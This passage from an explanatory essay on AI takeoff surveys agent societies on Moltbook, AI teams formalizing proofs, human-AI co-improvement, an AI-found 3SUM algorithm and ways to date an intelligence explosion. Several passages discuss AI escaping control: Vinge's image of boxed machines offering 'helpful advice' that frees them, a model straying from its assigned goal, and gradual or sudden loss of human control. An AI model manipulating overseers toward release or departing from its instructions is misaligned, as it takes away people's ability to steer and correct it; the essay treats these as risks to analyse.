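Agents often copied worthless material. In the first few days, 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates accounted for 16.1% of everything posted. Several of the most common templates advertised cryptocurrencies or ways to make money.

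The agents also seemed to have no shared knowledge of the site's leading users and posts. Li, Li and Zhou published 45 posts asking for the most influential users or most notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and five of those drew references to specific names or posts. The references were valid for only one post, and even those disagreed with one another. The record of replies also showed no lasting group of leading agents, as the most influential accounts changed from day to day.

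#### Whether the group was smarter than its members

*Superminds Test* reports the most direct test. The researchers posted 2,158 questions on Moltbook from planted accounts that looked like ordinary agents. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The discussions reached the right answer for 0.14% of the questions, while GPT-5.2 alone got 7.0% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7%. The researchers chose these two models because many Moltbook agents ran on them.

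Most of that gap arose because 98.4% of the questions received no comments. Of the 35 questions that did, the group solved three, while the two models working alone solved five and seven. That sample is too small to show that discussion made the agents worse, but it gives no sign that discussion helped. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

Two easier tasks help to explain the failure. In the first, the researchers posted school arithmetic problems and scattered the necessary facts among the comments. Of 103 problems, 93 got no response from other agents. The remaining ten got 17 comments, of which 12 attempted a solution and 11 were correct. In the second task, agents only had to read the last number in a thread and add the next. Of 50 threads, 35 got no response, and only six of the 17 comments on the other 15 continued the count correctly. The arithmetic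 results suggest that the agents seldom tried to combine information from several sources, but could do it when they tried.

Part of the silence may have come from how the site ranked posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that accounts without an established reputation were largely invisible to others, and the planted accounts could have been too. The agents also had little reason to answer. Every half hour, an OpenClaw agent fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server and followed it. When the site's operators added a firm rule or a new step to the checklist, the agents' behaviour changed immediately. They ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step.

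Moltbook is therefore a poor guide to the limits of AI groups. It shows that a large population of capable agents doesn't organize itself merely because it has somewhere to talk, but not what agents can do when they have a common goal and a reason to use one another's work.

### Teams with a common goal

The best examples come from mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in its language, so an agent can use another agent's result without having to trust that agent. Translating an existing proof into such a language is called formalization.

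In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic reports that they proved about 30,300 theorems and that the final proof uses 29,500 of them. The agents used Prove2Me, a platform that a Columbia University laboratory, DAPLab, helped build (DAPLab, 2026). The platform keeps all the statements in a single tree, linked by checked proofs, and divides the project into "missions" that agents and people can work on in parallel.

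Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a second, larger case, in which the company formalized the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Over 24 days, Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents that produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project drew on 715 papers and books, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues. The work also exposed a problem in one published argument, which the new proof avoids by another route.

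Dozens of agents working to a plan achieved more than the roughly 185,000 agents on Moltbook, who had no plan. The smaller group had all the mechanisms that Moltbook lacked: separate tasks, a checker that agents could not influence through flattery, and a permanent store of results that others could use. On Moltbook, 97.3% of comments never received an upvote, so agents had almost no way to tell which contributions were good.

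But people supplied much of the organization. Axiom's staff gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof and directed them throughout, and FormaTheoria stops and calls in a person when a case is doubtful. These projects are closer to the human-AI teams discussed in the next section than to a society of agents that runs itself. They also do not meet the definition of collective intelligence in *Superminds Test*, which excludes groups whose structure someone designed in advance. That exclusion matters less for a takeoff than for the question of whether order can arise spontaneously, since a designed group could still accelerate.

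The teams may also have gained only speed. Three dozen agents working for 11 days put in about 13 months of agent time, and nobody has shown that one agent with the same 13 months and the same library would have failed. FormaTheoria's 4.2-fold gain is also in speed. Formalization is also unusually easy to divide and check. A mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem told The Next Web, in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, that the result shows what formalization can now do but reveals nothing about mathematics. Agents formalizing a proof can settle disagreements by checking it in Lean, but a group that has to invent an idea or judge whether a business plan is sound has no such check.

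### Does the group's output raise its later ability?

However busy a group of AI systems is, it could take off only if the systems' interactions change what they do next. On Moltbook, agents wrote millions of posts, but reading, commenting and voting had no measurable effect on what they wrote next.

In the proof projects, early results clearly helped with later ones. The Claude agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, according to Anthropic's log, and went on to use such results to prove harder ones. But this is progress through a fixed task, and it does not show that the agents would be any faster at the next one.

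A better test would give the same agents a new task with the same amount of computing, once with access to the group's earlier output and once without. If they did better with it, the output would have raised their ability. For a takeoff, the advantage would also have to keep growing. Suppose a project takes 24 days and produces a library that cuts the time for later projects of equal difficulty by 10%. If the library never improves, each later project takes 21.6 days. If each later project improves it enough to cut the time by a further 10%, the tenth project takes about nine days.

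The materials for such a test now exist. In November 2026 Axiom released a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, described in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*. The library has about 16 million lines, and AI agents can import its definitions and theorems directly into new proofs. A believer in the social explosion would need to measure how much time this saves and whether the saving grows as agents add to the library. The models would have to stay the same throughout, because if a company trained a better model on the library and the next project went faster, the gain could come from the model rather than the group.

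## A takeoff driven by people working with AI and acting on its advice

In the proof projects of 2026, people chose the theorems and drew up the plans, so part of the intelligence in those groups was human. A takeoff could work this way from start to finish. People would use AI to do better research, some of that research would produce better AI, and nobody would have to build a machine that does all the research alone.

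### Intelligence amplification

The idea is slightly older than Good's intelligence explosion. *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report by the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) for the US Air Force, treated a person and their aids as one system. The aids were language, methods of working, training, and artifacts such as computers. Better aids can make the system more capable without any change to the brain. Engelbart doubted that a lack of intelligence held people back, and he saw no reason why gains in thinking shouldn't match the gains in travel since horses and sailing ships.

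Engelbart's strategy was to "pursue the quickest gains first" and use them to get the next ones, starting with computer programming. Programmers write the software that helps everybody else, so a tool that makes them more effective also helps them make better tools faster. This is a feedback loop like Good's, except that people are part of it. Engelbart didn't predict that it would run away, though he expected one improvement to set off others until every relevant discipline had come to a standstill. He also asked for experiments to measure the gains, "if any". In a fictional demonstration in the report, a researcher says that an augmented team is perhaps ten times as effective as three similar men without computers. The researcher also shows a process in which the computer asks him the questions and is "in the executive seat", so Engelbart had already considered that the person might not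 always lead.

Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification and presented it as a route to the singularity. He expected it to be easier than pure AI because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems, whereas AI researchers would first have to work out what people are and then reproduce all of it in machines. He also thought amplification was already happening, largely unnoticed, since every improvement in how people find and share information adds something to natural intelligence. In his view, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He thought the internet, which combines people and machines, might bring on the singularity first.

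Vinge also proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, to find out whether a person using a strong program could play better than the program itself. A fair test would compare the team with the program playing alone as well as with unaided people, because a team that beats unaided people may owe its wins entirely to the program.

### Co-improvement

Weston and Foerster (2025), who worked at Meta, applied the idea to AI research itself in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They define co-improvement as a collaboration in which people help AI to become more capable while AI improves people's research and understanding. It would cover everything from choosing problems and designing tests to running experiments and analysing errors. Developers would create benchmarks for how well a model collaborates on research, then train models to do better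 on them, as they have done with coding. In time, the collaboration would extend beyond AI research and raise people's abilities above their present level. Weston and Foerster call this co-superintelligence. They argue that this route is faster and safer than trying to build AI that improves itself.

They give several reasons why this approach would be faster. People and AI are good at different things, and AI can't yet do all of the research alone. AI's skills improve more when developers target them. Past breakthroughs also took researchers a lot of effort and many dead ends. Modern image recognition, for example, came from combining ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, with AlexNet, a new neural network. With AI's help, researchers could find the next such combination sooner.

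Weston and Foerster offer these reasons as expectations and report no measurements. Two of them would also favour full automation. If AI that assists researchers can shorten the search for breakthroughs, AI that replaces them might shorten it further, and developers who target autonomy will presumably get more of it. The complementary skills of people and AI favour collaboration, but Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people "in more and more dimensions". So the claim is plausible as long as AI can't do the research alone. After that, it depends on whether the person's contribution is worth the time it takes.

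This kind of takeoff could be safer because people can steer it. Those who take part in every step have more chances to notice a problem than those who start an autonomous process and look at the result. If a reviewer had an even chance of spotting a dangerous flaw at each of ten steps, the flaw would get past all ten only about once in a thousand times. But this assumes that the ten chances are independent and equally good, and the chances would get worse if AI became harder to understand at every step. Weston and Foerster hope that AI will help with this too, for instance by advancing the theory of machine learning enough for researchers to prove a system safe.

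They also expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, as the approach they reject would. The advantage would be that people had more opportunities to guide the process and knew more by the time such a system existed, but they would still have to control it or trust it.

In 1993, Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, but he admitted that he couldn't show it. He worried that amplifying individuals could create "a rather sinister elite". People also carry an evolutionary history of deadly competition, which a mind built from scratch might lack. His worry about an elite applies to co-improvement if only a few companies have the best AI research collaborators. Weston and Foerster would address this by sharing results openly, with restrictions where the risk of misuse requires them.

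In *Import AI 437*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called co-improvement a sensible goal but wondered whether its advocates were "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist", since automated AI research seemed imminent. Even if collaboration is faster today and safer in general, companies may drop it once autonomous research becomes faster.

### When AI supplies the idea

Weston and Foerster describe joint research in which people and AI exchange drafts, tests and criticisms. People can also take a finished idea from an AI and do the rest themselves. For example, an AI that only answered questions could design a better battery, and people would build the factory. Technology could leap ahead this way without any AI acting on its own. Klainerman's standard would not count such a leap, because it requires AI to sustain its own improvement without human direction.

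The clearest example so far comes from theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, as −5, 1 and 4 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for a network of n points. Researchers had sped up both methods slightly over the decades, but nobody had lowered either exponent.

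Most experts believed that nobody could. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier that gives two reasons. Many people had tried and failed, and for each problem there were some 15 to 20 others that either all had faster algorithms or all lacked them. The draft endorses the belief but expresses a wish for better evidence. For the conjecture that P ≠ NP, a theorem shows that a fast solution to one hard problem would give fast solutions to an enormous class of others. 3SUM had no comparable theorem.

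Both beliefs turned out to be false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model discovered the central algorithm after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security relies on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for average cases and then for all of them.

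With no human input, the session produced 16 million tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. That is about 12 million words, at a typical three-quarters of a word per token. A person following every step would need about 20 weeks to read it all, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week.

The session had no human input, but the algorithm depends heavily on earlier human work. Researchers had shown that a fast method for a certain problem about triangles in networks would also give fast methods for 3SUM and APSP, and they took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. The same result also offers a way to speed up 3SUM and APSP. The model found a fast method for a lopsided version of the triangle problem, in which one of three groups of points is much smaller than the others. Solving this version amounts to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only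 a few entries of the result matter. The model adapted a multiplication method from 1982 to skip the operations needed only for the other entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other methods, without success.

Anthropic shared the AI-discovered algorithm with the two researchers in September 2026 under a confidentiality agreement. They made it simpler and easier for others to understand, replaced one part with published results, and extended it to answer questions that arrive one at a time. They used Claude to help with the writing and check details, and an internal Anthropic model later verified the main results in Lean.

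In October 2026, Karingula and Lovett gave a simpler argument with weaker exponents in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. They directed the investigation and judged the proposals, while a large swarm of AI agents tried alternative proofs and simplifications. Their algorithm computes each wanted entry from seven products and saves time by reusing six of them for other entries.

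The boundary between the two ways of working isn't always sharp. In *Claude's Cycles* (2026), the computer scientist Donald Knuth described his shock at learning that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. He had come across the problem while writing a volume of his textbook *The Art of Computer Programming*. Claude found the solution, but Knuth had supplied the question and a conjecture about its answer.

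Vassilevska Williams later tested how close people had been to the 3SUM result. She and a student, Shyan Akmal, had already tried the right general approach and had notes on it from 2023. She gave these notes to two publicly available Claude models, along with the 1982 paper and another paper containing related conjectures to refute. Both models refuted the conjectures within half an hour and, after a second prompt, found the key algorithm within about 45 minutes. Without the notes, each model failed at the first step in all three attempts. This suggests that people working with weaker models could have reached the same result, though by then she knew that the 1982 paper held the missing piece.

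### Whether the idea makes AI better

An idea from an AI contributes to an intelligence explosion only if it helps make AI better at producing the next idea. The 3SUM algorithm does almost nothing directly to help with this. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, if the new method has no extra overhead. The number of steps would be halved only for a list whose length is a 377-digit number. Alman and Vassilevska Williams name practical algorithms as a goal for future work. Their result changes what computer scientists know about many problems, but it doesn't make AI faster to train.

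Faster matrix multiplication would be more relevant, because training or running a neural network mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a new method among the results that OpenAI released in October 2026. It multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, while the schoolbook method takes about n³ and the best exponent known before was just under 2.372. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the new method would take about a billion steps, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method.

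These figures also leave out overhead. Earlier record-breaking methods had so much overhead that they were slower than simple ones at any size people use. The new exponent would help AI only if someone turned it into a program that runs faster on real chips. AlphaEvolve's discoveries are less impressive as mathematics, but some have fed back into AI by helping to train its own language model.

People also can't count on AI to produce the specific idea they need next. Fortnow points out that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it received. Such a low success rate matters less in mathematics, where any of several hundred solutions is welcome, than in a feedback loop that depends on one particular improvement.

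Ideas from AI could also lead to cheaper energy or better chips, which would let companies run more AI. But a more productive economy would not amount to an intelligence explosion unless AI's inventions also made the AI itself improve faster and faster. Suppose these inventions raise economic growth from 2% to 5% a year and keep it there. After 20 years, output would be about 2.7 times its original level instead of 1.5 times. People might still reasonably call this a singularity in the sense of accelerating change, especially if daily life changed as much as output did.

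If people do part of the work in every round, each round takes at least as long as their part. If that part has a minimum length, such as a month to build and test a new system, Ord's result about generation times applies. Progress could still be extremely fast, but it could not reach infinity in a finite time.

### How much time the human part takes

A research project might take 100 days without AI. If AI takes over 80 days of that work and does it ten times faster, that part takes 8 days. People still need 20 days for the rest, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 5 times. If people were needed for only 2 of the original 100 days, the limit would be 50 times.

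In general, if AI does a share s of the original work k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The share is the fraction of time the tasks took before AI, which may be very different from their share of the finished product.

| Share of the original work that AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Limit |
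|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 98% | 8.5 | 34 | 50 |

The calculation assumes that people and AI work one after the other. If they can work at the same time, the project may finish sooner, but it will still take at least as long as the human part. A company could also run more projects at once. This would raise its total output, but it would require more people and would not shorten any single project.

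Thorstad used the same reasoning to argue that bottlenecks would prevent an explosion. But when people are the bottleneck, a company can try to give their tasks to AI. In the 28-day project, making the AI another ten times faster would save about 7 days. Giving the existing AI half of the people's remaining tasks would save 9 days, provided it did them as fast as its other work. Once AI does most of the work quickly, the best way to speed up the project is to give it more of the people's tasks.

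Competition would add to the pressure to automate. If two companies both had extremely fast AI, and people did 20% of the original work at one and 2% at the other, the second would move ten times as fast. Vinge expected such advantages to defeat any attempt to restrict automation, because a law against it would only ensure that someone else automated first. Collaboration may therefore be a stage before full automation, and many AI researchers expect AI to progress from assistant to autonomous developer.

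Co-improvement partly answers this by making the people faster too. If AI's advice lets them do their 20 days of work in 10, the project takes 18 days and goes 5.6 times faster. But working with AI also creates work. If people instead spend 5 extra days reading and checking the AI's output, the project takes 33 days and the speed-up falls to 3. Whether collaboration is faster, as Weston and Foerster claim, depends on which effect is larger. Researchers can measure this, and have begun to do so for programmers' output.

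### What people may still have to do

The human share may not keep shrinking. AI needs data that nobody has collected yet, new drugs and chips need physical trials, and someone has to judge which problems are worth solving and what counts as a good solution.

The need to gather data and run trials limits the speed of progress whether or not people are involved. If a drug trial has to follow patients for a year, it takes a year however intelligent its designer is. AI could reduce the number of failed trials, so that a project needed one instead of five in a row, but this gain can happen only once. These limits are a reason to expect a slower takeoff, but they don't guarantee people a part in it, because robots might eventually run the laboratory.

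Human judgement is harder to replace when the question is what people want. Weston and Foerster warn that a fully autonomous system might pursue a version of "solving AI" that ignores human needs. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that a new technology is worth its effects on the people who will live with it.

Still, AI may not follow the goals that people set. The Anthropic employee wanted better cryptographic constructions and got an algorithm that weakens the assumption behind them. This surprise was valuable in mathematics, but if an AI strayed as far from its instructions while designing its successor, the person who gave the instructions would have little control over the outcome.

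The necessary human judgement might also take very little time. If people did 2% of the work and extremely fast AI did the rest, 40 hours of human work would cover 50 weeks of research at the old pace. A person would have 48 minutes to judge each week's worth of results, so in practice they would mostly be acting on the AI's advice.

Vinge thought this kind of dependence could be dangerous even if the AI had no power to act. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines, physically or with built-in rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoners would last about half a minute for the masters. He argued that within a few years of their own time, the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would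 incidentally set them free.

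## Choosing the event that counts as the beginning

A takeoff that people slide into by following an AI's advice might have no obvious first day. Other kinds of takeoff have too many possible first days. Six events could count as the beginning, and they would probably happen in this order:

1. AI speeds up AI research at all.
2. AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do (the crossover).
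3. AI does all of the research on AI.
4. AI progress keeps accelerating without people.
5. The first superintelligence appears.
6. World economic growth jumps.

Which event counts as the beginning depends partly on which process is meant. Superintelligence arrives near the end of a takeoff, but Good thought it would set off the intelligence explosion, and Vinge considered its arrival the singularity itself.

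### From the first help to the crossover

People disagree about how much AI must contribute to its own development before the process counts as recursive self-improvement. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) lists Karpathy, Musk and writers on LessWrong among those who use the term for any feedback from AI's abilities into its development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth that needs no people.

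The broad definition is easy to check. A company could assign tasks at random to researchers with and without AI and see who finishes sooner. But any gain, however small, meets the definition. *Superintelligence 6*, the notes of a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses Google as an example. If Google made searching 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the company's next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast.

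Ordinary software therefore met this standard long ago. Engineers use computers to design better computer chips, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that the broad definition could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. It is true that the loop has begun in this sense, but that is not very informative without the size of the speed-up. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggested watching for AI that makes AI researchers ten times as productive. That threshold is arbitrary, but it is high enough to exclude search engines.

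Bostrom's crossover is the point beyond which a system's improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" instead of by other people's work on it. In his model, the speed of progress equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of making the system smarter. Effort grows mainly because people add staff and money before the crossover, and mainly because the system is getting better after it. Bostrom placed the crossover after AI reaches the human level and before one system matches the whole of civilization. It could come before the human level, because AI might do most AI research while still worse than people at many other things.

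To observe the crossover, someone has to divide the credit for joint work between AI and people. In the earlier example of a 28-day project, AI did 80% of the original workload, but the human part took 20 of the 28 days (71%).

Published figures have the same problem. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose above 80% by May 2026. In August, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. The crossover seems to have already happened there by the first measure but not by the second.

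### From full automation to superintelligence

Once AI takes over the last human task in AI research, people no longer limit how fast the research can go. Jack Clark and a co-author at Anthropic use this event to define recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI *could* do as well and as cheaply as people from research that it actually does, so the event can have two dates. Regulation or slow adoption could keep people employed in AI research for years after AI becomes able to replace them.

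Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking how many researchers a company employs, how they spend their time, and what share of the company's research budget goes to capital instead of labour. They put less trust in benchmarks, which mainly test software engineering and give little evidence of who chooses which ideas to pursue. They recommend using several metrics together because a single one can mislead. For example, a company that buys more computers raises its capital share even if AI does no more of the research than before.

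A more basic problem with using full automation as the beginning is that it doesn't guarantee acceleration. If the returns ratio is below 1, progress slows down in a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of computers.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore focus on self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to make progress speed up while the number of researchers, the amount of computing and other outside inputs stay constant. People can still take part, as long as the acceleration doesn't depend on adding more of them. This could happen before full automation, unless the definition is stricter and requires AI progress to accelerate with no people at all.

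*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes a similar threshold. A small gain in AI's research ability makes later research more productive, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries. Suppose the gain could make later research 4% more productive, half of that benefit survives testing and deployment, and further progress becomes 1.6% harder. The ratio of surviving benefit to added difficulty is then 2% divided by 1.6%, or 1.25. Because this ratio is above 1, the gain grows from one development cycle to the next. If only a third of the benefit survived, the ratio would be 0.83 and the gain would fade. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold just by getting its human reviewers to approve good ideas more efficiently.

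A laboratory might cross the threshold without anyone noticing at first. Suppose a small head start would fade by 63% a year without feedback, and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research. With a ratio of 1.1, just above the threshold, Burtsev's equations imply that the head start would take nearly 11 years to double. A laboratory with a ratio of 0.9, just below the threshold, could be making much faster progress because it had more staff and computers. The speed of progress alone therefore doesn't show which laboratory has crossed the threshold.

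Fermi's nuclear pile illustrates what would count as the beginning. According to Yudkowsky, the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, and after each step the neutron level rose and then steadied. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the level would keep climbing, which it did. The equivalent test for an AI laboratory would be to stop adding people and computers and see whether progress still accelerated, but a company racing its competitors is unlikely to try this.

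Superintelligence marks the point at which machines can have ideas that no person could have. To observe it, people would have to compare AI with the best humans at practically every intellectual task. They could still be arguing about the last few tasks long after AI had transformed research, so choosing this event could date the beginning much too late.

### Christiano's doubling-time test

Economic growth is a more public sign. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that slightly weaker AI would arrive before the most powerful kind and would already transform the world. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling requires average growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%.

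History mostly follows this pattern. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for exceptions, in which world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The industrial revolution did not break the pattern. Estimates of output in prehistory are very rough, so the two exceptions are weak evidence of how suddenly growth could change.

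Christiano designed the test to tell slow takeoffs from fast ones, but the start of the four-year doubling could also serve as a starting date. A takeoff that passes the test would not necessarily feel slow. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines AI that is a perfect substitute for human workers and triples its output every year. If human output stays at 1, the economy grows like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
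|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and even slight growth in human output would complete the doubling. The takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's test, even though annual growth rises from 7% to 100% in three years.

A jump in economic growth may come too late to mark the beginning. An AI that works only inside a laboratory adds little to world output, and companies need time to reorganize around a new technology. If an AI system seized control suddenly, growth might not jump beforehand. Growth could also jump without superintelligence, as in Hanson's scenario.

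Tom Davidson's model avoids some of the delay because it is based on which jobs AI could do, whether or not employers use it. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do 100%. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The 20% mark gives an earlier starting date than output does, but it is harder to verify, because nobody can be sure that AI can do a job until someone has used it for that job.

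### How the driving process limits the choice

Neither full automation nor acceleration without people can mark the start of a takeoff driven by people working with AI, because the collaboration would already be over. Even the crossover might never happen, since people could keep contributing more than half of the research while AI made them faster and faster.

Supporters of co-improvement could instead choose a threshold for how much research speeds up, such as tenfold. They could also ask whether progress keeps accelerating while the number of researchers stays constant. Superintelligence would work as a starting event only if a person and a computer together could count as one superhuman mind, as they do in Vinge's third route.

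Tests of individual systems could miss the start of a takeoff driven by interaction between them. Burtsev extends the threshold to networks of laboratories that learn from one another's improvements. Two laboratories that each have a ratio of 0.8 would see their gains fade if they worked separately. But if each gains another 0.3 from the other's work, they have a ratio of 1.1 together, and the gains grow. An inspector who examined either laboratory alone would still conclude that it was below the threshold.

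Economic growth is a better marker for the start of a takeoff that depends on robots and chip factories than for a takeoff based on software alone, because building and running factories shows up in economic statistics.

### Six ways to date one invented takeoff

Suppose a laboratory's research speed-up is 1.1 in year 1, 1.5 in year 2, 2.5 in year 3, 5 in year 4 and 20 in year 5. AI takes over all of the research in year 5, and the first superintelligence appears in year 6.

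| Starting event | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research at all | Year 1 | The speed-up is above 1 |
| Crossover | Year 3 | AI accounts for more than half of the progress |
| Full automation | Year 5 | AI does all of the research |
| Acceleration without people | Year 5 at the earliest | People take part until then |
| First superintelligence | Year 6 | It appears in that year |
| Jump in economic growth | Unknown | The laboratory's figures don't cover the economy |

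The crossover date comes from comparing progress with and without AI. In year 3 the laboratory makes 2.5 years' worth of progress. People alone would have made one year's worth, so the other 1.5 years' worth, or 60% of the total, depends on AI. In year 2 that share was only 33%.

Self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, could have begun well before year 5. If the laboratory kept its staff and computers constant and its research went faster in year 2 than in year 1, the acceleration could be dated to year 2. If the laboratory instead doubled its computers every year, the extra computing might explain the faster progress, and the speed-up figures could not show whether the acceleration was self-sustaining.

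People can agree about every fact of a takeoff and still date its beginning five years apart, if one counts any help from AI and chooses year 1 while another waits for superintelligence and chooses year 6. If economic growth jumped only in year 9, a third person could put the start eight years after the first.

The choice of date also affects how useful the date is as a warning. If each speed-up lasts a full year, the laboratory makes about 30 years' worth of progress in five years, and 20 of those come in year 5. A government that started preparing in year 1 would have five years before superintelligence, but it would be acting on a gain worth only about five extra weeks of research. If it waited for full automation, it would have much stronger evidence but only about a year left. The crossover in year 3 is a compromise, if people can agree on how to measure it.

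### Whether anyone can recognise the beginning when it happens

Some people think that a beginning of this kind can be recognised only afterwards. This is true of a four-year doubling, which nobody can confirm until the four years are over. In a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant imagined that US output doubled in 15 years and then doubled again in seven. An observer would first suspect a new, faster mode of growth at the end of the seven-year doubling, years after the faster growth began.

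Self-sustaining acceleration can also be hard to interpret at the time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it can stop, for example when a shortage of data or computing weakens the feedback. Anyone who counts it as the beginning of the singularity only if it leads to superintelligence has to wait to see whether it does.

Fermi had an accurate theory of his nuclear pile, so he did not have to wait to know when its chain reaction had become self-sustaining. AI researchers have no comparable theory, but better measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research would make them less dependent on hindsight. Recognizing full automation would require even less hindsight, because a laboratory can tell whether people are still doing any of the research.

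People outside an AI laboratory may not be able to tell whether the chosen event has happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that many of the most informative indicators are proprietary, such as how many experiments a laboratory runs and how much of their design comes from AI. Two participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* mentioned another sign, that companies might keep their best models to themselves for an advantage in research. Outsiders would then lose access to the systems they most needed to test.

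Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report AI's share of research contributions and how fast algorithms are improving, so that governments could detect the start of an intelligence explosion. They acknowledge that future research still has to define the event precisely enough to measure. Until then, two governments with the same reports could disagree about whether the explosion had begun.

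### The start and the point of no return

The point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, need not coincide with the start. Fermi's reaction sustained itself, yet his team shut it down after 28 minutes. In the invented timeline, the laboratory could probably stop its research in year 3 by switching off its computers. Whether it could still do so in year 6 would depend on factors such as where copies of the AI were running and who relied on them, which can't be inferred from the research speed-up.

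The point of no return could also come before some of the starting events. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* compares AI with the European conquests. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and the essay argues that the rest of the world could no longer easily reverse this. World economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. This shows that control can shift long before growth jumps, but one historical case can't show how likely that is with AI.

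There may be no single day on which people lose control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how people could gradually hand over important decisions until they had lost both their influence over civilization's future and any realistic way to regain it. Even after handing over decisions, people have not reached the point of no return as long as they can replace the AI or take the decisions back.

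Chan and colleagues warn that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". This is a reason to prepare before the start, but it does not mean that the start is already too late. Evidence that AI does most of a company's research could show that the crossover has happened there. Showing that the world is past the event horizon, as Klainerman reads Altman's phrase, would require evidence that people could no longer stop or reverse the process.

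## Checking a claim that the singularity has begun

Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He then predicted quite confidently that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He also assumed that people could still influence the outcome, since he wanted them to solve the problem of getting AI to act on what they really want, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. So he was not claiming that the future had become unforeseeable or that nobody could change it.

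When Altman claimed that the takeoff had started, he was describing people working with AI. He expected existing tools to help researchers create better AI systems. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI that updates its own code autonomously. He thought superintelligence was close but had not arrived. He was therefore using the weakest available starting event, the point at which AI speeds up AI research at all. The only evidence he mentioned was that some scientists reported being two or three times more productive.

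He also described progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential looks this way from every point, so its shape is no reason to date the takeoff to 2025 rather than 2015.

### Later statements by Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Anthropic

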